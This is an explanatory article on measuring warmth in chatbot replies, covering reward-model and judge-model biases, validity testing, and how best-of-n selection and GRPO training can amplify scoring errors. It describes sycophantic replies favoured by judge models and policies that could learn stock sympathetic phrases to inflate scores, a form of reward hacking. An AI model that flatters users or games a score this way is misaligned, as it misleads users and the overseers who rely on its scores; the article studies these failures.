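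It is difficult to change only the tone of a response, because the language model that researchers use to rewrite it also tends to correct spelling, tidy the layout or change the length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by rewriting twice. If the original is positive, GPT-4o makes it negative, then makes the negative version positive again. The researchers discard the original and compare the two rewrites. Both have had their spelling corrected, so the correction no longer affects the difference between them.

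One test of the method used a trait that should not affect the score: whether a film review begins with a vowel. Spelling mistakes were added only to reviews that began with one. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with "It" again, keeping the correct spelling, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct result, that the opening vowel has no effect.

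The method works only if GPT-4o makes each accidental change, such as correcting spelling, as often when it makes a text gloomier as when it makes it happier. Each change must also affect the score by the same amount whatever the tone. If a reward model penalised spelling mistakes only in cheerful texts, for example, the effects of the corrections would not cancel out.

Reber and colleagues found that sentiment had a larger effect on several leading reward models than a simple comparison of positive and negative texts implied. Length had a smaller effect than simple comparisons implied, and they suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Arena's large length coefficient doesn't contradict this, because it describes human votes rather than reward model scores, and longer answers may also be better.

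The sentiment result is weaker evidence about warmth. Many of the texts were film reviews, and enthusiasm for a film doesn't reveal the writer's intentions towards the reader. Reber and colleagues also rewrote chatbot replies, and changing the tone sometimes changed the facts. In one example, a list of what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do became a list of what it does not. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original meaning. The reward model may have been penalising a false statement rather than a negative tone. A second rewrite can't correct for this, because the falsehood appears in only one of the two versions.

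### Where models and people disagree about flattery

A reward model that responds to tone might be predicting human preferences correctly. To check, Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make pairs of responses, then showed the same pairs to people and to models. They tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They did not test cheerfulness, but their sycophantic responses were often cheerful too, such as one that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

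The sycophancy test used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

Four reward models trained on Skywork data did better on average, and preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, and choosing at random would give 50%. The reward models had therefore learned roughly how often people prefer flattery, but very little about which pairs they prefer it in.

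Across all five traits, people on average slightly disliked the responses that exaggerated a trait (a correlation of −0.12 between the trait and their preferences), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). This pattern would arise if the reward model had turned small imbalances in its training data into general rules. However, because the rewrites exaggerate each trait, annotators may notice jargon or flattery that they would overlook in an ordinary reply.

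### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, known as the base model, to produce a score instead of text. The base model's earlier training on books and websites can therefore affect the scores even before developers train it on human choices.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked two groups of words from psychology. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships and are closely related to warmth. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual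 goals and are closer to competence.

Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than Llama-based ones did. Among their ten top-scoring answers, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training on instructions or preferences.

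Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both bases, with the same data, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. With a different dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

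Two developers could therefore train on the same human choices and get reward models that value warmth differently. It is uncertain whether they would, because the experiments scored single words, and a reward model that scores the answer "love" highly might not do the same for a loving reply to a question about tax. Christian and colleagues think that training on human preferences handles tone fairly well, compared with deeper values.

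### A bias to remove or a preference to respect

If people like friendly replies, a reward model meant to predict their preferences should score friendly replies higher, and removing this effect would make its predictions worse. Li and colleagues accept that people value style as well as substance, and they present style control as a way to see the two separately. The preference for a positive tone remains after controls for length, formatting and model strength, although it becomes smaller.

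Some of the models' preferences, though, are errors even if human preference is the only standard. Judge models chose flattery far more often than people did, and the difference between Gemma and Llama can't reflect what users want, since it remains when the human choices are identical.

Human preference may also be the wrong standard, because a reply can please its readers and still be bad. People vote when they read a reply, before they have acted on its advice. Someone who doesn't know that St John's wort is dangerous with sertraline could sincerely vote for response B. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

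Removing the preference can also make reward models disagree more with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to exaggerate one of the five traits. Disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did and the correction widened that gap.

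The evidence best supports the view that some users want a positive tone in some situations. A reward model receives the prompt, so it could in principle learn to reward jokes at the user's expense after "Roast me" and a plain style for code, but only from training pairs that cover those situations. Casual conversation accounts for about 4% of the English votes in Caoui's data, and messages from bereaved people are presumably a small fraction of that. A reward model trained on similar data would have learned which tone to reward almost entirely from other kinds of request, and might give response D points for enthusiasm that would suit a question about holiday plans.

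Subtracting points for every positive reply would not fix this. Arena's "positive" class includes friendly and supportive replies as well as cheerful ones, so the penalty could apply to response A, whose sympathy a warmth score should reward.

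## Testing whether a warmth score measures warmth

Warmth has no answer key, so a developer needs several kinds of indirect evidence that a score measures it. Social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and socioeconomic status. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach apply social science methods to computer systems that score people, such as models that rate teachers or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They distinguish reliability from seven aspects of validity and stress that validity is a matter of degree, so no single test can establish it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine judge models.

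### Kinds of evidence

The simplest test is to read some high-scoring and low-scoring replies. A score has face validity if its results look plausible. The crude rubric from the running example fails because it ranks the empty response D above A. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that an implausible score is invalid, but a plausible one may still measure the wrong thing.

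Content validity concerns what goes into the score. Fiske and colleagues define warmth as including both friendliness and sincerity. The four-criterion rubric covers friendliness well, but it covers sincerity only through its penalty for unearned praise. Jacobs and Wallach also require a measure to leave out anything outside the construct, and the added penalty for dangerous advice fails that requirement.

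The formula also has to combine the parts correctly. If it adds up points, kind sentences can make up for a cruel one. Suppose a reply reads: "I'm so sorry about your mum, love. I'm here if you want to talk, though most people are over it by now." Most readers would probably remember the cruel ending, but the rubric would give the reply 1.00 because it acknowledges the feeling, addresses the user in a friendly way, offers support and contains no praise.

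Reliability is easier to test, because a developer can score the same response again. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Judge models may pass this test too easily, because developers can set them to choose the most probable token every time, which makes their answers nearly identical from run to run. Scoring the response again after changing the rubric's layout or the order of its criteria is a harder test.

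Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, which need to be sound themselves. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of models that predict reoffending and use arrests to measure crime. Such models will tend to agree with one another, partly because they all miss crimes that lead to no arrest. SocioT Warmth and a judge model could likewise agree because both respond to friendly pronouns.

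A warmth score has discriminant validity if it can be distinguished from measures of other traits. Warmth and positivity overlap, so a correlation of zero between their scores would be suspicious, but a correlation close to 1 would suggest that the developer has measured one trait twice. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model used the predicted cost of care as a measure of need, and only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with comparable needs, because Black patients had less access to it. The score therefore measured access as well as need.

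A warmth score has predictive validity if it can forecast something that wasn't used to build it, such as whether users say afterwards that they felt cared for. Hypothesis validity is closely related, and means that the scores reproduce what researchers already know about warmth. For example, if Fiske and colleagues' finding about mean and kind acts applies to chatbots, adding a mean sentence to a warm reply should lower the score more than adding a kind sentence to a cold reply raises it. A developer could test this with a few hundred edited replies.

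Jacobs and Wallach also count the consequences of using a score as part of its validity, and even an accurate score could do harm. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), participants described AI with a metaphor and then discussed a personal decision with a chatbot. Each standard deviation increase in the metaphor's warmth was associated with 55% higher odds that the participant would ask the chatbot to supply a judgement, decision or similar answer for them. This is only an association, and it concerns people's views of AI rather than the tone of replies. But if warmer replies do make users hand over more decisions, a developer could raise an accurate warmth score and leave users more dependent.

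### Measuring agreement

Most validity tests compare two sets of ratings. A correlation measures how closely the two sets rise and fall together, from −1 (a perfect inverse relationship) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect positive relationship). To calculate Pearson's correlation, researchers convert each rating into standard deviations above or below the average of its set, multiply the two values for each reply, and average the products. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks, so only the order of the replies matters.

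Correlation doesn't reveal whether a judge model consistently rates replies higher than people do. Suppose people rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 for warmth, and a judge model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the two ratings differ for every reply. This wouldn't affect best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores. It would matter if the developer blocked every reply with a score below 3, since the judge model would let through a reply that people had rated 2.

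The formula for kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge model each label 80 of 100 replies as warm, and they agree on 84 of the 100. If each had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

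On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, usually by the square of the distance, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. In the example of the generous judge model, ordinary kappa is −0.23 and weighted kappa is 0.71. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works with any number of raters.

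AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is useful when people have sorted texts into two groups, such as warm and cold, and a model has scored each text. It is the probability that a random warm text scores higher than a random cold one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every warm text above every cold one give 1. The estimate that SocioT Warmth orders 71 in 100 pairs correctly is therefore an AUROC of 0.71.

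All of these numbers depend on how consistent the human ratings are. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) notes that random error in either the automatic measure or the human evaluation can weaken evidence of validity. Under the usual assumption that the errors are independent, the effect on a correlation is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

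If a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a flawless warmth score would correlate with them at only about 0.71. Averaging over more people helps, and psychologists predict how much with the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. In Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, the reliability of one trained rater was between 0.49 and 0.55, depending on the criterion. The average of three raters had a reliability between 0.74 and 0.78, as the formula predicts. If one rater's reliability is 0.5, it would take nine raters to reach 0.9.

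### Right on average, wrong on single replies

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average. Suppose a judge model's warmth ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Over 400 replies, the standard error of the average is 1 ÷ √400, or 0.05 points, so a developer could usually tell apart two chatbots whose true averages differ by 0.2 points. But if two single replies differ by half a point and the errors follow a bell curve, the warmer reply would get the higher rating only about 64% of the time.

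Systematic errors don't cancel out in this way. They can still go unnoticed in a comparison of averages if both chatbots write the overrated kind of reply equally often. But when a developer compares single replies, the same error can determine which one they choose.

Han and colleagues found both kinds of result in a study of interpretation, a task that resembles judging warmth because it often depends on implied feelings. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the interpretations, and trained people rated a sample of 60. Claude and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest, and their rankings of all five had a Spearman correlation of 0.60. With only five models, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), and the human average for each model came from only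 12 excerpts.

People and the judge model sometimes scored the same excerpt very differently. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. People gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge model gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said they were astonished. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", which a model turned into a description of extensive experience as an educator. People gave that description 2.22, and the judge model gave it 5.

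The judge model's coherence scores correlated most strongly with the overall human ranking of the five models, at 0.67. But 59 of the 60 sampled excerpts received the highest coherence score, so the scores were almost useless for choosing between individual interpretations. A warmth judge that gives nearly every polite reply the top score would have the same problem.

### Telling warmth apart from agreement with the user

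A judge model's scores might correlate well with people's warmth ratings because the model gives higher scores to replies that agree with the user. Researchers can test for this by measuring two traits, such as warmth and agreement, by two methods each and comparing all the correlations in a table. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced this table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, in 1959, and *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* applies it to measures used in machine learning.

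Suppose people and a judge model each rate 200 replies for warmth and for agreement with the user. The invented correlations below show what the developer might find. Each number in brackets is the reliability of one set of ratings.

| | Warmth, people | Agreement, people | Warmth, judge model | Agreement, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, people | (0.80) | | | |
| Agreement, people | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
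| Warmth, judge model | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.92) | |
| Agreement, judge model | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.72 | (0.94) |

Warmth scores from people and from the judge model have a correlation of 0.50, and a developer who looked only at warmth might be fairly satisfied with that. Their scores for agreement with the user have a correlation of 0.60. Both correlations compare one trait across two methods, and they should be higher than the correlations between different traits.

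In people's ratings, warmth and agreement correlate at only 0.30, so people often rated a reply as warm even though it contradicted the user. In the judge model's ratings, the two traits correlate at 0.72, which is higher than the correlation between the judge model's and people's ratings of either trait. This pattern is a sign of a halo effect, in which a general impression of a reply, or one prominent trait, affects the ratings of its other traits. The judge model's warmth score also correlates with people's ratings of agreement (0.40) almost as strongly as with their ratings of warmth (0.50).

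Random error in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, as the earlier formula implies, raises the human raters' correlation from 0.30 to 0.36 and the judge model's from 0.72 to 0.77.

This judge model would probably prefer response B to response A. To confirm the problem, the developer could write a set of replies in which warmth and agreement are unrelated, with equal numbers of each combination. The running example already includes warm disagreement (A), warm agreement (B) and curt disagreement (C), and "Fine. Start it tomorrow." would add curt agreement. A strong correlation between the judge model's warmth and agreement ratings would then have to come from the judge model.

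Human ratings have halo effects too, so their 0.30 isn't a perfect estimate of how closely the traits are related. The two methods may also share errors. If people and the judge model both give responses higher warmth scores just for being longer, for example, their ratings will agree more than they should.

### What human validation studies have found

The most detailed test of judge models on a subject close to warmth is about empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 English conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions, for a total of 21 questions. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered every question, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crowd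 workers, who are paid to do small tasks online, had rated the same conversations.

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini's, and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.) Kumar and colleagues conclude that judge models approach the reliability of experts and are generally reliable where experts are.

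The comparison somewhat favors the model. The figure of 0.58 comes from comparing one expert with another, while Gemini's ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which contains less random error. The prompt also included three example conversations with expert scores from each collection. The result therefore shows that a strong model given expert-scored examples can imitate these experts quite well, but it may not hold for a judge model that receives only the instruction "Rate the warmth of this response."

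Agreement varied greatly depending on what was being rated. Experts agreed well on whether a reply asked questions that encouraged the other person to say more (median kappa 0.69), and Gemini agreed with them even better (0.86). Experts agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). This may be because raters can see a question in the text but have to guess whether a reply communicates understanding, as they do for much of warmth.

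One question was whether a reply expressed warmth, compassion, concern or similar feelings. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.56. Kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.70 for the crowd. With only 50 conversations rated on a three-point scale, that difference means little, but the general advantage of models over crowd workers may not extend to warmth.

Gemini agreed least with experts on whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions, with a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between experts. This is worrying if a warmth score is meant to find cold replies. Crowd workers had trouble too. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding.

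The experts' own ratings overlapped heavily. One set of nine questions asked, among other things, whether a reply would make the person feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for. For eight of the nine, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in their ratings. These feelings may go together, or the experts may have formed one general impression and repeated it. Either way, a rubric with all nine questions would provide far fewer than nine separate pieces of information.

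Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much smaller check on warmth itself. They had a judge model rate people's metaphors for AI from 1 to 5 on warmth and on valence, which is how positive or negative the description was. They instructed the model to score the two independently and not to confuse physical temperature with social warmth. A psychology student labelled 100 of the 507 metaphors. Across both traits and two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

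These results suggest that the judge models put metaphors in roughly the same order as one careful reader. With only one annotator, we can't tell how much another reader would have agreed, or whether an AUROC of 0.80 is due to the model's mistakes or the student's. The sample is also small. If the student had placed 50 metaphors in each group, a standard formula would give a 95% range of about 0.71 to 0.89 around the lowest AUROC. To test for a halo effect, we would also need to know whether the warmth scores matched the student's valence labels as well as they matched the warmth labels, which the AUROCs for warmth and valence don't show.

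The check was reasonable for its purpose, since the researchers used the scores to look for a trend among many participants, and random errors would usually make such a trend harder to find. The check would be poor support for using the same judge model to choose a reply to a grieving user, because the texts were short descriptions of AI, not replies.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, used more raters to check a judge model for a different stylistic trait, the quality of analogies in explanations. Fifteen Americans rated explanations of 30 concepts, each in three versions. One version came from a plain request and one from a request for an analogy. For the third, Xu altered the model's internal activity to encourage analogies. The raters didn't know which version they were reading. Across the 90 explanations, their average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the judge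 model's scores, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 0.76. Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64.

Xu also tested whether the raters had just preferred good writing. Their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge model's scores for analogy quality as with its scores for fluency or following instructions. This is useful evidence that the raters distinguished analogy quality from these other traits, but it covers only part of a multitrait-multimethod table. The raters didn't score fluency, so Xu couldn't check how strongly people's own ratings of fluency and analogy quality correlated.

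The three versions were also very different. People rated the plain explanations 1.32 out of 5 on average, and the explanations written when a model was asked for an analogy 3.80. A judge model that could detect only whether an explanation contained an analogy would therefore do fairly well. The correlation was lowest, at 0.50, for explanations by Llama 3.1, which Xu attributes to the smaller differences between its versions. For the same reason, a warmth judge could do well when tested on loving and hostile replies but poorly when ranking sixteen polite candidate replies from one chatbot.

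### When people disagree for good reasons

Low agreement between raters sometimes means that the question is unclear. *iRULER* (Bai, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking badly written criteria to lower agreement. A developer can fix this with better definitions and examples. But raters can also understand the question and still react differently to the same reply. To tell the two apart, the developer can have the same people rate the same replies again a few weeks later. If they repeat their earlier ratings but still disagree with one another, the disagreement is not just carelessness.

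Suppose half of the raters consistently give response D a 5 for warmth because they find it loving, and the other half give it a 1 because they find it fake. The average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that everyone rates 3. A judge model that predicted 3 for both would match the human averages, even though no rater gave D a 3. The developer should keep the individual ratings, report how widely they vary, and check whether particular groups of readers account for the split.

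Choosing raters partly means choosing a definition of warmth. Kumar and colleagues compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings with those of the people who had originally asked for support, which was possible for six of the nine questions about feeling understood, cared for and so on. The crowd workers agreed with the support-seekers more closely (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Experts may therefore be better at applying a theory of good support but worse at predicting how a reply felt to the person who received it. Kumar and colleagues caution that support-seekers and crowd workers may both have given generous ratings out of politeness, which would make their judgments look more alike than they are.

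Jacobs and Wallach argue that when people understand a construct in conflicting ways, developers should state which understanding they are measuring, because the choice depends on values and can't be settled mathematically. If a score is meant to measure warmth as readers experience it, the recipients' judgments seem the best reference. A company that trains helpline volunteers might reasonably prefer the experts' judgments.

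Recipients' ratings can also depend on things outside the reply. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, exaggerated or understated its abilities. Before starting, people who had read an exaggerated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, although the descriptions did not affect the quality of the work. Participants rated usefulness and intelligence, so applying the result to warmth is a guess, but it is a good reason to hide models' names from raters.

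Differences between cultures in what counts as warm need a separate test. All 200 of Kumar and colleagues' conversations were in English, and the participants in the metaphor study were English speakers in the United States, so neither result shows how well a judge model would rate a condolence in Japanese. A good test would use replies that local people wrote or would normally receive, with ratings from local readers. Checking whether the judge model gives a translated reply the same score as the original isn't enough, because a reply that is warm in one language may be presumptuous when translated faithfully into another.

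A judge model could largely agree with local readers about which replies are warmer within each language, yet still score one language unfairly low. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which men and women both exaggerated their height, but men did so more often and by more. The reported heights could still put people of the same sex in roughly the right order, but comparisons between the sexes would be unfair. Similarly, suppose local readers in two countries give their replies an average of 4 for warmth, but a judge model gives one set 4.1 and the other 3.2. Training a single model on these scores would penalise the second country's way of being kind. Comparing the judge model's average error in each language would reveal this, although readers in the two countries may also use the scale differently.

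### Why validity may not survive selection and training

These results have been shown only for the kind of text the researchers sampled. Kumar and colleagues used only replies written by people, so even an ordinary chatbot reply differs from their sample. Replies differ more when a developer has selected them for high warmth scores or trained the model to produce them.

In ordinary writing, sympathetic phrases and real attention to the reader often occur together, so a judge model that responds mainly to the phrases can match human ratings quite well. But when responses are selected or a model is trained for higher scores, adding a phrase is usually an easier way to raise the score than paying closer attention to what the user said. As replies with the phrases but without the attention become more common, the phrases become a weaker sign of attention and the score becomes less valid, even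 if the judge model and its rubric haven't changed.

A validation sample may not reveal this problem. If one in a hundred ordinary replies resembles response D, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, overrating it would barely affect the correlation. But a policy trained on the score could learn to write like D most of the time, and the judge model's rare mistake would then affect most replies.

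Correlations also tend to fall when replies are more alike in warmth, even if the judge model's errors stay the same size. Suppose a warmth score correlates at 0.8 with readers' ratings in a varied test set. If the candidates for best-of-n selection vary half as much in warmth, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation falls to about 0.55.

A developer can collect new human ratings of the selected or trained replies, preferably from people who don't know which model wrote them, and repeat the tests. The rubric may also need to change. Bai and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators add, split and revise their criteria as they see more outputs. An evaluator who first sees replies like D after training might add a stricter criterion against hollow praise. The revised rubric would then need its own validation, because the earlier results apply only to the old one.

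## What choosing the highest-scoring response does

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, a judge model or reward model scores them, and the software sends the user the highest-scoring one. If responses tie for the highest score, the software picks one of them at random or takes the first in the list. The developer pays to generate and score all n responses.

### Turning the same scores into training

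A developer can avoid generating n responses to every message by using the scores to make training data. The simplest way is to keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt and train the policy to imitate it. The policy then tends to write something like a best-of-n response on its first attempt.

The developer can also build preference pairs, labelling a high-scoring response "chosen" and a low-scoring one "rejected", and train the policy to favour the chosen response. In the running example, responses A and B scored 1.00 on the four-criterion rubric, D scored 0.78 and C scored 0.22. If B and C became a pair, the policy would learn to prefer B's dangerous advice to C's correct warning.

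Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) treats all the responses to one prompt as a group and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The four scores in the running example average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A and B each get an advantage of +0.79, D gets +0.09 and C gets −1.66. Training therefore reinforces the safe reply and the dangerous one equally, and makes the accurate but curt reply less likely.

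If every response scores 1.00, the average is also 1.00 and every advantage is 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the same happens when every response scores 0, so the policy learns nothing from the scores whether all sixteen replies are warm or all are rude. Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and *ExTra* (2026) shows that only this penalty still affects the policy when all the scores are equal.

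Ties become more common as the policy improves. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), groups with equal scores almost always consisted of responses that met every criterion rather than none. A modern chatbot would probably stop learning quite early from a warmth rubric that requires only an acknowledgement and a friendly phrase.

Near-ties cause a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If fifteen responses score 1.00 and one scores less, the lower one gets an advantage of −3.87 whether its score is 0.78 or 0.99. A single mistake by the judge model could therefore strongly discourage a good reply. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a version without this division, in which the update's size is proportional to the spread of the scores, so a near-tie has little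 effect.

Researchers have tried several ways to deal with ties. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO, which discards groups with equal scores and draws new ones. *RuACT* (2026) instead splits a criterion that every response meets into finer ones, and keeps up to three that some responses meet and others fail. For example, "acknowledges the feeling" might become "mentions how recent the death was", which A does and B doesn't. That would break the tie, but for a reason unrelated to the drug advice.

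### How much of the winning score is warmth

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate if each candidate's score is its true warmth plus an error:

score = true warmth + error

If both vary independently among the candidates, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their variances add. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The correlation between score and true warmth is about 0.71, which would look respectable in a validation study.

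The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. True warmth and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, or 1.25.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero becomes:

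expected true warmth = score × variance of true warmth ÷ (variance of true warmth + variance of error)

With a worse judge model, whose errors have a variance of 3, the highest-scoring of 16 responses would have a higher expected score of 3.53 but a lower expected warmth of 0.88. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

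Selection also changes any other quality that correlates with the score. If accuracy has a correlation of −0.2 with the score and the relationship is linear, the winner's expected accuracy is about 0.35 standard deviations below average (0.2 × 1.77). If 10% of ordinary candidates contained a serious error and accuracy followed a bell curve, about 17% of winners would contain one.

| n | Winner's expected score | Expected true warmth | Expected change in accuracy, in standard deviations | Winners with a serious error |
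|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.21 | 14% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.35 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | −0.47 | 20% |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 takes four times as much compute and adds only 0.41 to the expected warmth. The loss of accuracy grows in proportion to the gain in warmth, so using fewer candidates reduces the loss but reduces the gain by the same proportion.

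The correlation of −0.2 and the 10% error rate are invented. The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same policy, as they normally are in best-of-n. It also assumes bell curves, independence of warmth and error, and a linear relationship with accuracy, all of which are less certain. Gains are measured in standard deviations among replies to one prompt, so if a chatbot's candidates all sound much alike, a gain of 1.25 may be too small for a reader to notice.

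### How far selection moves from the original model

Best-of-n changes how likely the user is to get each reply, without changing the policy itself. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, they divide its probability after selection by its original probability and take the natural logarithm, then average the results over the replies that selection returns. A divergence of 0 means selection has not changed the probabilities.

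For best-of-n, the divergence is at most:

log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Converted from logarithms, these values mean that selection makes a typical reply it returns at most 1.9, 6.3 and 24 times as likely as before. Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be much lower. For example, it is 0 if all the candidates tie and the software picks one at random.

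Choosing the highest-scoring of n candidates can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was, because the reply has to be among the candidates to be chosen. Best-of-16 will therefore rarely return something the policy writes once in a million attempts, but it can make an uncommon fault common. If 5% of a policy's replies resembled response B and they always outscored the rest, users would get such a reply 56% of the time with n = 16.

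### When a few errors are enormous

In the worked example, more candidates always meant more warmth, but that result depends on how the errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

If scoring errors are bell-shaped, huge errors are so improbable that a very high score usually comes from a warm reply with a moderately large error. But a very high score is most likely due to a single huge error when the errors are heavy-tailed, and the reply itself is probably no warmer than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold falls back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises.

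A decline can start when the judge model rewards a rare feature unrelated to warmth. Suppose the judge model from the worked example also adds 10 points to any reply containing one stock phrase, which appears in 1% of candidates regardless of their warmth. With n = 16, the phrase appears in only 15% of candidate pools, and the winner's expected warmth is 1.07. With n = 64, it appears in 47% of pools, and expected warmth drops to 0.93. With n = 256, expected warmth drops to 0.58. By n = 1,000 it has recovered to 1.06, because the pool now contains about ten replies with the phrase and the software picks among them partly by warmth. With heavy-tailed errors, expected warmth would not recover this way, because larger pools would keep producing larger errors.

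*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the main cases for a quality with an upper limit. With bell-shaped errors, the selected response approaches the best possible one as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, its quality plateaus, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average. Even without heavy tails, selection can do worse than a random choice if the judge model's scores are most erratic for cold replies, because the very highest scores then go mostly to those replies. Replies like D, which some readers find loving and others fake, might get such erratic scores.

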